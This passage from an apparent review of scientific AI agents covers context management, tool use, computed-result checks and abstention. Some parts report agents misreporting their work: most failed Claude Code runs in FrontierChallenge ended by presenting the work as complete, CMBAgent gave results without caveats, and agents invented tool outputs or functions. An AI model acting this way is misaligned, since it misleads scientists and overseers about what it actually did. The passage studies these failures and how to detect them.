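The results were different for 14 harder tasks, in which the model plans a whole experiment to join pieces of DNA. When they had tools, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with files than with inline sequences. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to the length of the sequences, often 3,000 letters or more. That is plausible, because to run a program on an inline sequence, a model has to copy the sequence into the program letter by letter, and one wrong letter can ruin the result. If the sequence is in a file, the program reads it directly. But the evidence is weak, because each of the 14 tasks is worth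 seven points and Inspect Evals found that GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of them on biosecurity grounds.

Files also add steps, because the agent has to open them and look in the right place. When Sen and colleagues delivered search results in files, grep lost much of its advantage over embeddings. A file seems best for long, exact material that a program will process, such as a genome or a table of measurements. A paragraph that the model needs to read might as well be inline.

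### Scores since March 2026

Newer models score much higher on LABBench2 than the best overall average on Edison Scientific's leaderboard, which was 60.9% for GPT-5.2 with tools. In August 2026, Google DeepMind gave totals of 82.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 81.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 80.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 76.1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google's table of 2 September, which Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026) transcribes, adds 86.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 84.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 82.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. All seven newer totals come from Google's tables, including those for its competitors' models.

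Neither table lists the tools, modes or benchmark parts behind its totals, so the totals may not be comparable with the March average. As a rough check, the best March scores on each of the leaderboard's 15 parts average only 67%. The five weakest parts were DNA sequences, experiment plans, databases, supplements, and figures that the model had to find. If those five stayed at their March levels and the other ten had perfect scores, the average would still be 80%.

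If Google averaged the same 15 parts, models must have improved a great deal at fetching evidence and handling exact sequences, but the improvement could be much smaller if Google supplied the figures and sequences directly. A breakdown by mode would show which it did. For now, the March gaps are better evidence of what makes these tasks hard than of how often a current model fails.

### A token budget for twenty chunks

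Suppose the agent has found twenty relevant chunks about K-17. At the sizes PaperQA2 used, a chunk is about 2,250 tokens and its summary about 300. A whole paper of 60,000 characters is about 15,000 tokens. Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens for that model, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* lists an introductory price of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens.

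| Evidence in the context | Tokens | Share of the limit | Input cost of each model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 whole papers | 300,000 | 28.6% | 22.5 cents |
| 20 whole chunks | 45,000 | 4.3% | 3.4 cents |
| 20 summaries | 6,000 | 0.6% | 0.45 cents |

Summaries cost more than the last row suggests, because a model first has to read all twenty chunks and write the summaries. If the same model does this, the step costs about 5.6 cents (3.4 for input and 2.25 for output). An agent that answers in a single call would do better to read the chunks directly.

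Most agents make many calls, and the scaffold sends the context again each time. Over k calls, the cost in cents is:

whole chunks: 3.375 · k

summaries: 5.625 + 0.45 · k

From the second call, the summaries are cheaper in total. After ten calls, the chunks have cost 34 cents and the summaries 10. But providers often charge less for cached text, which the model has already processed. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the summaries don't become cheaper until the eleventh call.

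These are small sums, so for one chemist's question the choice should depend on accuracy. A summary removes distracting material, but it keeps only what seemed relevant when it was written. If the chemist asks about K-17's solubility an hour later, a summary written to answer the IC50 question probably won't mention it. A summary can also omit an exact value's unit or conditions. A sensible compromise is for the agent to use the summaries to decide which chunks matter, then load the original text of those chunks before copying a number. Five originals plus the twenty summaries come to 17,250 tokens, well under half the tokens in all twenty original chunks.

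### What should travel with a passage?

Chunking can separate a value from the compound, enzyme and conditions it belongs to, so each passage should have a short header naming them. The paper titles that OpenScholar attaches to passages help identify the subject but not the species or the pH.

For the chemist, a good header would hold the title, section and page, the species and assay conditions, the publication date, the version of the paper, and the date someone last checked for corrections. A table needs its column headings and units, and a figure needs its caption. An identifier or file path lets the agent reopen the source.

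Twenty such headers at 60 tokens each add 1,200 tokens, which is less than 3% on top of whole chunks but 20% on top of summaries. They are worth keeping even with summaries, because without them neither the model nor the chemist can tell whether 8.0 µM conflicts with the 21 µM in Paper C or the two values come from different conditions.

### Position and length

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use all of them equally well. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varying that document's position. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the right document came first, 54% when it was tenth, and 63% when it was last. It scored 56% with no documents, so providing the right document in tenth place did not improve its accuracy.

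That model is long obsolete, and tests from 2025 put more weight on length and the type of question. *NoLiMa* (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the relevant passage, which make the passage easy to spot. In one example, the text says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% with short contexts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Eleven of the 13 models fell below half of their short-context scores, although all of them supposedly supported at least 128,000 tokens.

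Long inputs can hurt a model's performance even when it finds the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance dropped by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when they could repeat all the relevant information perfectly. It still dropped when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space. Performance improved when the model first wrote out the relevant evidence and then solved the problem from that shorter text.

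Scores from 2026 are much better, at least for finding things. Google DeepMind's eight-needle test hides eight near-identical requests in a long conversation and requires the model to reproduce the response to a particular one. Google DeepMind reports 97.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 93.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 at up to 128,000 tokens. Its *Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers an earlier Gemini model, describes the 128,000-token figure as cumulative, so the average could be high even if scores fall at the longest lengths. The test also requires only copying, so it doesn't measure whether a model can combine an IC50 from one paper with a molar mass from another and notice that a third paper used the wrong species.

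So the 2023 figures should not be applied to current models, but the weakness may well persist on harder tasks. Allowing for it takes little effort. Anthropic's prompting guide recommends placing long documents near the top of the context and the question at the end. An agent has less control over the order, since each new tool output is added at the end. By the fortieth call, the passage from Paper A may be in the middle of the context. Reopening it just before the calculation takes one tool call and puts it back at the end.

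### Should the agent just read everything?

If twenty whole papers take up less than a third of the context, an agent can load them all instead of retrieving passages. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) compared the two approaches using models of that time. Loading the full text raised average scores by 7.6 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1 for GPT-4o, but cost much more. Because both methods gave the same answer for over 60% of questions, the paper suggested trying retrieved passages first and loading the full text only when the model judged that the passages did not contain the answer.

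Adding more retrieved passages can reduce accuracy, and its effects should be considered separately from those of loading a full document. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) found that for many models, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of passages grew. A stronger retriever could make the decline worse, because the wrong passages it returned looked more like right ones. In the chemist's case, a passage giving an IC50 for K-71 against the same enzyme is harder for the model to ignore than an unrelated paper on bird migration.

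In the more recent LABBench2, GPT-5.2 did almost as well on figure questions when it received the whole paper as when it received the figure, so a model of that generation seems able to handle one complete, relevant paper. LABBench2 did not test the harder case of twenty papers with similar tables. Loading the full text of a single known paper is reasonable and keeps each value with its conditions. For a large set, it makes more sense to start with passages and open the full papers behind the ones that matter.

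Models can struggle with documents even when they fit easily in the context. On GDP.pdf, a test of expert understanding of PDF documents, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 34.0%, the best result among the five models in Google DeepMind's table. Tabbit describes the measure as an "all pass rate", a strict way to grade, so the score does not mean that the model misread two-thirds of each document.

### What to remove as the context fills

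Long research tasks generate far more text than any context can hold. Edison Scientific ran 13 models on BixBench3, a set of 20 computational biology tasks on the scale of whole studies. An average attempt took 6.8 hours, processed 102 million tokens and cost $43. The longest processed 1.07 billion tokens.

Much of such a total can be the same text processed again and again. If each step adds a tokens and the scaffold removes nothing, the model processes this many tokens over n steps:

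a + 2a + … + na = a · n · (n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the context reaches 600,000 tokens after 300 steps, but the model has processed about 90 million in total because it processes the whole context again at each step. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. Anything the scaffold removes early therefore saves tokens at every later step.

The lightest option is to clear old tool outputs. The scaffold replaces the text of Paper A with a short note saying the output was removed, but keeps the agent's request and anything it wrote about the result. The agent can reopen the paper if needed. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that clearing improved performance by 29% on an internal set of search tasks and cut token use by 84% in a test with 100 turns of web search. Anthropic sells the feature and the tasks are not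 public, but an improvement is plausible because an agent without clearing may fill its context window.

Compaction removes more. When the context approaches its limit, a model summarizes the work so far, and the agent continues from that summary with an otherwise nearly empty context. The agent can still follow the task, but each compaction can lose details that nobody knew would matter. Suppose the summary includes "IC50 = 8.0 µM (Paper A)" but omits the pH. When the agent later finds the 21 µM in Paper C, it no longer has the pH that would explain the difference. A second compaction may also remove the attribution to Paper A.

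Hiding old tool outputs may be good enough, without having a model summarize them. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared the two methods on a set of software bugs. Hiding old outputs cost about half as much as leaving everything in, and solved about as many problems as summarizing. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, a large open model, the agent solved 54.8% of the bugs with old outputs hidden and 53.8% with everything left in. A coding agent can always open a file again, but a scientific agent may be working with a database that has changed since the first call, or an instrument reading that it can't repeat. In those cases the scaffold should save the original output to a file before clearing it, and the summary should keep the file's path along with the value, its unit and its conditions.

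The remaining option is to keep bulky output out of the context. Suppose a database returns 10,000 measurements of K-17 and related compounds, at 30 tokens per row. Loading them all would take 300,000 tokens. The agent can instead write a short program that calls the database, selects the rows for K-17 and the human enzyme, and prints the twelve that match, so that only 360 tokens of results enter the context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that calling tools from code reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of knowledge retrieval rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5%.

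Filtering the table in code saves tokens, but the model doesn't see the other 9,988 rows. If the database lists some results under "K17" without the hyphen, the program leaves them out and the twelve rows still look complete. An agent reading the full table might have noticed the second spelling. The program can also print the number of rows before and after each filter, the distinct compound names, the units, and a handful of rejected rows. These extra lines add perhaps 200 tokens and give the model a chance to catch the mistake.

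## How are agents grounded in databases, software and computed results?

In the K-17 example, the molar mass came from a database and the 16.5 mg came from a calculation. To get them, the agent had to choose suitable tools, fill in their inputs correctly and interpret the results. A clumsy literature search usually still returns something relevant, but a wrong input to a database or simulation program often produces a precise number that answers a different question. In March 2026, database questions were among the parts of LABBench2 with the weakest results.

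### What the model needs to know about a tool

A model usually receives tools as function schemas, which give each tool's name, description and argument types. The model has to guess whatever the schema leaves out, based on software in its training data. For the compound database, a careful designer might supply the following.

| What the context holds | Example | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
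| Description | Returns measured properties of one compound, with salts listed separately | The agent picks a tool that predicts properties instead |
| Argument schema | `compound` is text; `form` is "free base" or "hydrochloride" | The agent omits the form and gets whichever record comes first |
| Units | Molar mass in g/mol, concentration in µM | A thousandfold error |
| Documentation | Defaults, spelling rules, known gaps | "K17" finds nothing, and the agent concludes that no record exists |
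| Worked example | One complete request and its output | The agent invents argument names |
| Returned result | 412.5, g/mol, free base, record number, database version | Nobody can trace the number later |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, gives tools a common way to supply this information. A tool's owner runs a server that lists the available tools and their schemas. The scaffold passes the list to the model and forwards the model's requests to the server. A laboratory can therefore write one server for an instrument and use it with any compatible agent. MCP standardises how agents find and call tools, but it does not translate a research question into the terms a tool expects, as Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow*. For example, an agent connected to a genetics database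 may not know the database's code for "British".

Strict schemas may matter most for weaker models. *NIMO Controller* (2026) describes an MCP-based system for running automated laboratories and tests whether models can turn plain English into ten typical workflows. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna got all ten right. Models small enough to run locally generally did better with a format based on Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types. Ten typical workflows are too few and too easy to show whether the format also helps the strongest models.

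### Choosing among hundreds of tools

If a laboratory offers 500 tools and each schema takes 200 tokens, loading them all would put 100,000 tokens in the context before the agent had done anything. Many of the descriptions would also be similar. The scaffold therefore needs a way to find the right tools, just as it does for papers.

*SciToolAgent* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a hand-built knowledge graph of hundreds of tools in biology, chemistry and materials science. The graph records what each tool does, its input and output formats, its safety level, and which tools can feed into which others. A planner model retrieves tools from the graph and arranges them in a chain. An executor runs the chain, retrying after errors, and a summarizer either writes the answer or sends the problem back to the planner.

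The links between tools matter because users rarely mention every step in a question. In one SciToolAgent example, a user asked what salicylic acid and acetic anhydride produce and whether the product is explosive. The reaction predictor returned the product in SMILES, a way of writing molecules as text, but the safety lookup needed a CAS number, a registry identifier. The agent had to add a conversion step that the user had not mentioned. On 531 questions, SciToolAgent reached 94% accuracy, about ten points above earlier agents, with GPT-4o judging whether its answers matched the reference answers.

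That test assumed that the graph already covered the necessary tools. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SciToolAgent-Evo*, made half the tools unknown at the start, with only minimal descriptions, and tested several methods on a new set of 900 questions. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 35.9 | 24.1 |
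| Plain retrieval (RAG) | 43.3 | 39.1 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 52.2 | 39.7 |
| ReAct | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| Reflexion (ReAct with self-critique) | 50.7 | 57.7 |
| SciToolAgent | 37.9 | 46.4 |
| SciToolAgent-Evo | 64.3 | 67.3 |

With GPT-5.4-mini, plain retrieval scored nine points below prompting the model to reason step by step. With Gemini-3-flash, the two methods were level overall, but retrieval was better on tasks that needed one or two tools (62.9% against 56.5%) and worse on those that needed five to ten (15.4% against 24.1%). A plausible reason is that searching with the original question finds tools that resemble it and misses the converters in the middle of a long chain.

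SciToolAgent-Evo works around this by having the agent write a short request for each tool it needs, then searching with those requests. Removing this step substantially lowered its scores. For each request, the agent also has to decide between a known tool and an unfamiliar one. It gives each option a a score:

score(a) = θₐ · x + α · √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

Here x holds four numbers: how well the best known tool fits, its lead over the runner-up, how well its recorded properties match the request, and how often trying unknown tools has worked. The first term estimates the chance of success from past results (θₐ). The second is a bonus for options the agent has rarely tried in similar situations (Aₐ summarises that experience), and α sets its size. When an unfamiliar tool works, the agent completes its description and adds it to the graph.

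The comparison somewhat favours the new system because it had practised on training tasks. Removing that practice lowered its score by 14.9 points, more than its 12.1-point lead over the next-best method with GPT-5.4-mini. Even with practice, it answered only about a third of the hardest questions.

### Fourteen calculations in cosmology

An agent that picks the right program must still use it correctly. Rawat and Flek (2026) measured how much a program's documentation helps agents do this in *Plausible but Wrong*. They tested CMBAgent, an open-source research agent, on 14 calculations with CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. The first six calculations need one call to CAMB. The last combines several calls with corrections for gravitational lensing and instrument noise.

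The study compared three systems. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had one attempt to write a program. CMBAgent without documentation could run code and revise it for up to 50 rounds. The full CMBAgent could also search CAMB's documentation. Each system attempted each task ten times, for 420 runs in total. Rawat and Flek state that all three used GPT-4o-mini, but they also refer readers to CMBAgent's default settings for the models its agents use. If the models did differ, this would affect the comparison with GPT-4o-mini alone more than the comparison between CMBAgent with and without documentation.

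A run scored zero unless it produced a file with at least two columns of numbers, covering at least 95% of the expected range and number of points. Otherwise its score was parameter accuracy times numerical accuracy:

Score = PAS × NAS

PAS = 1 − Σ wₚ εₚ / Σ wₚ, where εₚ = min(|agent's value − correct value| / |correct value|, 1)

NAS = 0.2 · S_NRMSE + 0.3 · S_SMAPE + 0.5 · S_CCC

PAS measures whether the agent gave CAMB the right inputs. A missing parameter counts as an error of 1. The five core parameters have a weight w of 2, and the rest have 1 or 1.5. If a task had only the five core parameters and the agent omitted one, PAS would be 0.8. NAS compares the agent's curve with a reference curve, using the typical error relative to the curve's range, the average percentage error, and a measure of agreement in shape, level and scale. The formula multiplies PAS by NAS, so correct inputs cannot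 make up for a wrong curve.

Rawat and Flek also put each run into one of four classes, of which only the first three are failures:

| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| A: code failure | No valid output file |
| B: wrong parameters | Valid file, PAS below 0.5 |
| C: wrong computation | PAS at least 0.5, NAS below 0.5 |
| D: correct | PAS and NAS both at least 0.5 |

Class D is generous, since a run with a score of 0.25 can count as correct. The average scores are more informative.

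| System | Runs with a valid file | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | About 0 |
| CMBAgent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

The bare model's code failed visibly to the user in about 91% of runs. Letting the agent run and revise its code prevented many of the crashes, but most of those runs then failed silently. About 47% of all runs without documentation fell into class C, which was roughly three-quarters of the runs that produced a valid file. Adding documentation then raised the score nearly sixfold.

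Two tasks still scored poorly with documentation, at 0.09 and 0.02, while the other twelve averaged about 0.98. In the first, most runs omitted the setting `raw_cl=True`, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000, and every run left out a contribution from gravitational waves. In the second, the agent correctly calculated a quantity at each angular scale, but then averaged the values into a single number when the task called for a curve. CAMB's documentation does not specify the units of these quantities or how to process them afterward. A worked example might have supplied both, but the study did not test that.

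### Four inference problems and their missing warnings

Rawat and Flek also gave CMBAgent four research problems in which it had to plan an analysis, fit a model to real data and report the results. They allowed five runs per problem and scored each fitted value against a published one:

r = max(0, 1 − |agent's value − published value| / 3σ)

Here σ is the published uncertainty, so a value three σ away scores zero. The recovery score is the average over the values that matter for the problem.

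| Problem | Recovery score | What the agent failed to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy from supernovae | 0.97 | The data could not determine the expansion rate that it reported |
| Dark matter in the galaxy NGC 3198 | 0.05 | Several fits were physically implausible |
| Masses and radii of exoplanets | 0.73 | Runs disagreed, and one fit stopped at the edge of its allowed range |
| Galaxies acting as gravitational lenses | 0.00 | The result was about 4σ from the published value |

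The supernova problem had the best score and perhaps the most misleading answer. The agent estimated the share of dark energy at 0.722, almost exactly the published 0.720. But it also reported an expansion rate, which these data cannot determine without an independent measure of distance. That figure reflected only the range of 50 to 90 that the agent had allowed, and it was not counted in the recovery score. Rawat and Flek describe the inclusion of the expansion rate as a departure from the task, but they explicitly asked for it in their prompt. The fair criticism is that the agent reported the rate without warning that the data could not determine it.

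For NGC 3198, the fitted mass of dark matter varied by a factor of about 800 between runs. The output of one run noted the elongated shape of its plot, a sign that changes in mass could be offset by changes in concentration, but none of the runs' estimates came with a caveat. On the exoplanet problem, three runs gave 127, 203 and 118 Earth masses for the mass that separates two types of planet, and the published value is 127. The reported score of 0.73 looks too high for such variable results. Applying the formula to those three runs gives about 0.54, and leaving out the worst run gives 0.72. Only one of the five runs on gravitational lenses produced usable output.

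These failures come from too few runs and too old a model to give a rate for current agents. More recent evidence suggests that warnings are still missing. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested agents on 97 multi-stage scientific workflows. Average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9, but only 3.1% to 20.6% of workflows met every requirement. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent scaffold, 75.5% of failed runs ended with language that presented the work as complete.

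### Writing a whole workflow

When an analysis chains a dozen programs, scientists often use a workflow system, which runs the steps from a written specification so that others can repeat them. Galaxy has a graphical interface, while Nextflow uses scripts. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Build and Execute Computational Workflows* (2023) predicted that researchers would soon be able to describe such workflows in a chat window.

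In *From Prompt to Pipeline*, Alam and Roy (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on designing ten bioinformatics workflows, five for each of two workflow systems. All three models could design a Galaxy workflow to find the gene segment with the most single-letter variants on chromosome 22. When run, the GPT-4o and Gemini versions both found the same segment as the published tutorial, with 27 variants.

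Most of the mistakes were in local details. One workflow matched regions of the mouse genome to genes. The regions file labelled chromosomes with numbers such as 1, 20 and 21, but the gene file used chr1, chrX and chrY. GPT-4o left out the conversion, so the workflow could not match the two files properly. In a methylation workflow for Nextflow, GPT-4o invented modules called `fastqc_raw` and `trim_reads`, when the real ones were `fastqc` and `trimgalore`. In a workflow for annotating bacterial genomes, it recommended tools that Galaxy did not have, even after three different prompts. Gemini produced a usable version of that workflow on the first attempt.

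Alam and Roy attribute some of the corrections to role-based prompts, in which they told the model to act as a workflow developer. But in their second prompt for the mouse data, they also explained that the labels were numeric and needed converting, and in the one for methylation, they asked for exact names from the official modules. The extra information probably helped more than the role.

Models have even less knowledge of the specialised systems that run workflows on supercomputers. *Do Large Language Models Speak Scientific Workflows?* (Yildiz and Peterka, 2024) tested whether models could write configuration files for three such systems. A later version of the study tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Average similarity to a reference file was between 34 and 45 on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding one example file to the prompt raised it to between 84 and 92. In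 a separate test, longer instructions did not consistently help.

The example mattered because the models were using incorrect names. For a system called Wilkins, o3 wrote `inputs` and `outputs` instead of `inports` and `outports`, and one example corrected this. In another task, o3 and Gemini each invented a function for sending a number between programs. An OpenAI model also cited a nonexistent Wilkins manual, with a link to a blog. The similarity score is a weak measure of success, though, because a file with `inputs` in place of `inports` can closely resemble the reference and still not run.

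### Keeping domain knowledge in a file

An example in a prompt helps only the person who included it. Balis and colleagues argue for putting the knowledge in such examples into lasting documents, called Skills, that experts can read and correct. For a workflow that analyses human genetic variation, one Skill maps "British" to the code GBR and "European" to EUR, and another gives the coordinates of genes and regions.

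The model uses the Skills to turn a scientist's question into a short form that lists populations, chromosomes and regions. Ordinary code then builds the workflow from the form, so the same form and measurements of the data always give the same workflow. The scientist can inspect the plan before anything runs. On 150 test questions, the percentage of forms with every field correct was:

| Model | No Skills | Vocabulary Skills only | All five Skills |
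|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.4% | 70.7% | 62.0% |

Most of the gain came from the lookup tables of codes and coordinates, which is unsurprising because the test required exact coordinates, and models rarely produce these correctly from memory. GPT-4.1-mini did worse with all five documents than with two.

People can audit a file, which is the stronger argument for using one. A geneticist can read the table, correct an entry, and see from the version history which runs used the old one. A wrong entry will affect every run until someone notices it, but fixing it takes one edit. Balis and colleagues tested only one kind of analysis, and each new field would need its own documents and its own code for building workflows.

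### How tools fail without an error message

Suppose the chemist's agent searches a database for "K17", without the hyphen, and gets an empty list. It may conclude that nobody has measured the compound. The same thing can happen if the database times out and the scaffold returns an empty list instead of an error. The model then receives the same result for a misspelling, a timeout and a real absence of data. The tool should return a status, the query as the database interpreted it, and the number of records searched, along with any matches.

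Error messages alone are a poor guide to which results to trust. In *FrontierChallenge*, tool errors were common in both successful and failed runs, presumably because agents often recover from them. The existence of an output file is not a much better guide. In *StructureClaw* (2026), which tested agents on structural engineering, 87.0% of attempts in "generic-only" runs passed the check for a model file, but only 25.0% passed a strict check that the model represented the right structure.

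A numerical result is hard to interpret without its units or scale. One of CMBAgent's exoplanet runs reported the logarithm of the dividing mass as 4.94 without giving the base, so Rawat and Flek could not compare it with the others. The run may have been right, since a natural logarithm would make the mass about 140 Earth masses, which is close to the published value, but base 10 would make it about 87,000.

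A model can also invent a tool's output. In a text-based loop like ReAct, the model writes a request, and the scaffold has to stop it there and insert the real result. If the scaffold fails to stop it, the model may write a plausible result itself. Modern function-calling interfaces keep tool outputs in separate messages, which makes this easier to prevent. But an agent that fails to download a dataset can still type plausible numbers into a file and analyse those.

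The CMBAgent study does not show how often agents invent results. Its first check would accept a file of made-up numbers if the file had the right shape, and its classes do not separate invented results from faulty calculations. Invented function names, as in the supercomputing tests, are better documented and usually easier to catch because the code fails when it runs. To catch an invented result, the scaffold can compare the numbers in an answer with its own log of tool outputs, which should be kept where the model cannot edit it.

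### Checks on a computed result

Typed outputs prevent some errors. If the database returns 412.5 with separate fields for the unit (g/mol) and the form (free base), the program that calculates the mass can reject a record for the hydrochloride salt. A check on the units can confirm that mol/L × L × g/mol gives grams. A range test could require a mass between 1 mg and 100 mg, which would catch a thousandfold mistake but not the 18.0 mg from using the wrong salt, so the form field is still necessary.

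For simulations, a reference calculation gives a stronger test. In a standard epidemic model where almost everyone starts out susceptible, the share z of people eventually infected satisfies:

z = 1 − exp(−R₀ · z)

R₀ is the average number of people each early case infects. With R₀ = 2, z is about 0.80, so a simulation that gives 0.72 is wrong. The formula doesn't use the simulation's solver, so it can't share the solver's errors.

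Reruns show whether a result is stable. *StructureClaw* reports that "automatic execution" succeeded in 82.9% of single attempts, but only 67.3% of combinations of task and agent setup succeeded all three times. *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows* (2026) describes a more demanding design, in which an agent builds a genetics workflow 20 times and researchers compare the results with a hand-written pipeline. The agent can read the input data but cannot change it, so a bad run cannot corrupt the input for the next. The comparison is important because reruns can repeat the same mistake. Reruns alone would have exposed the 800-fold spread for NGC 3198, but not the gravitational-wave contribution that CMBAgent left out every time.

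With a provenance record, researchers can trace an error and find everything it affected. Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) tested such records together with other checks in *Structure Before Intelligence*. Their system fixes the units, tolerances and source files before a run, and identifies each file by a hash, a short code that changes if the contents change. It logs which version of each input went into each result. Neither the agent nor the system's decision rules can loosen a tolerance to make a result pass.

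The team deliberately added faults to many of 60 test cases from two workflows, one that analysed a published table and one that simulated epidemics. They then compared ways of deciding which of the 120 results to release:

| Method | Results released | Invalid results released | Valid results delivered | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything at the first failed check | 48 | 0 | 48 | 13.0 |
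| Stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 64 | 15.5 |
| Required checks and repairs | 120 | 37 | 83 | 11.1 |
| Extra checks on every result | 119 | 0 | 112 | 25.2 |
| Extra checks guided by estimated risk | 106 | 0 | 100 | 19.7 |
| Extra checks placed at random | 111 | 3 | 101 | 21.8 |

Cost is in the study's own units. The number of valid results delivered excludes any that the system later withdrew.

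With required provenance checks and repairs, the system detected and recalculated all ten results that used an outdated input, and all ten came out valid. But all 30 results with errors in the content itself passed the checks, because their records were complete and their files intact. The other seven of the 37 invalid results involved corrections that arrived late.

Extra checks on every result caught all of these errors, partly because Acharya and colleagues included a silent error in the test only if at least one of the optional checks would detect it. The checks may miss real errors. The team also added this comparison after seeing the first results.

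The risk-guided method tries to save on checks by estimating the probability p that a result is invalid. The team set the cost of withholding a result at 30. An invalid release costs 150 for the error plus the same 30, since the user still lacks a valid result. Releasing is therefore better when:

180 · p < 30, or p < 1/6

This method used 31% fewer extra checks than checking everything, but delivered 12 fewer valid results. It is unclear whether the risk estimates put the checks in the right places, because placing them at random released only three invalid results and the test was too small to distinguish three from zero.

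Adding a language model to choose repairs and review results brought no measurable benefit. However, the three main models were fairly small, and the reviewer approved everything it saw because its instructions were to approve any result without a failed or missing required check. A better reviewer might help.

Extra checks do not always improve the finished work either. Taghavi and Bhavani had a coding agent inspect the existing code before each stage and check the output afterwards. These steps raised the average rating given by Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, by 0.15 on a five-point scale. But in a small blinded comparison, people preferred the version without the steps 19 times, preferred the version with them 8 times, and called a tie 33 times.

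## What do agents do when the evidence they need is missing?

In the K-17 example, the agent found an IC50 in Paper A. Suppose instead that nobody has measured K-17 against the human enzyme, or that the only measurement is in a paper the agent cannot open. The agent should then abstain, that is, decline to answer because the evidence does not settle the question. Agents often give a number anyway, and even recent models differ greatly in how often they do this.

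### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition that many later studies use. A question Q and a context C have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, so a question about an IC50 needs a concentration. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the context is still sufficient if Paper A misprints its IC50. Joren and colleagues left out truth because a system has to judge sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer.

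Context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since Texas also has a Paris. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it clear that the country is France.

An agent can lack sufficient context in three quite different situations:

| Situation | What the agent has found about K-17 |
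|---|---|
| No evidence | Nothing |
| On-topic evidence without the answer | Papers on K-17's synthesis and solubility |
| Partial evidence | An IC50, in a passage that does not name the species |

Partial evidence is probably the most dangerous case, because it gives the agent the right kind of number to report. The agent can still reply usefully by giving the IC50 and saying that the species is unknown. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests agents that don't have permission to read some of the documents, and distinguishes safe partial answers from those that falsely appear complete. A test that rewards only abstention would miss this difference. Scientific agents are in much the same position when papers are behind paywalls.

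An agent's reason for abstaining also helps the user decide what to do next. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system that tells the user whether its collection lacks the whole topic or only the needed information. A chemist might try another database if the whole topic is missing, or plan an experiment if only the needed information is missing.

### What models did in 2024

Joren and colleagues asked whether wrong answers came from poor retrieval or from poor use of good retrieval. They labelled 115 difficult question-and-context pairs by hand, recording whether each context was sufficient to answer its question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example but not the right answers, matched these labels 93% of the time. Checking only whether the context contained the known answer gave the same label 81% of the time. The team then used Gemini to label three larger question sets. In Musique,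 a set of multi-step questions, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, even though they were supplied with the questions.

When the context was sufficient, larger models answered more accurately. On Musique, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 83% of these questions right, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B got only 23%. When the context was insufficient, the larger models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. The problem was milder on the 52 hand-labelled pairs with insufficient context, where every model abstained at least half the time. Even so, Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong on 40% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 37% and GPT-4o on 15%.

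A system that abstained whenever context was insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the leading models were right in 35% to 62% of those cases on the larger sets. They sometimes remembered the answer, guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question, or filled a gap in the text from parametric knowledge. Those answers are unsupported even when they are right, so a scientist may be more willing to lose them than someone who only needs a correct answer.

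The team's alternative was selective generation, which decides whether to release an answer after the model has written it. It uses a sufficiency label s (1 or 0) from a separate, smaller model, and the answering model's own estimate r of the chance that it is right. A logistic regression combines them:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b₀ + b₁ · s + b₂ · r)])

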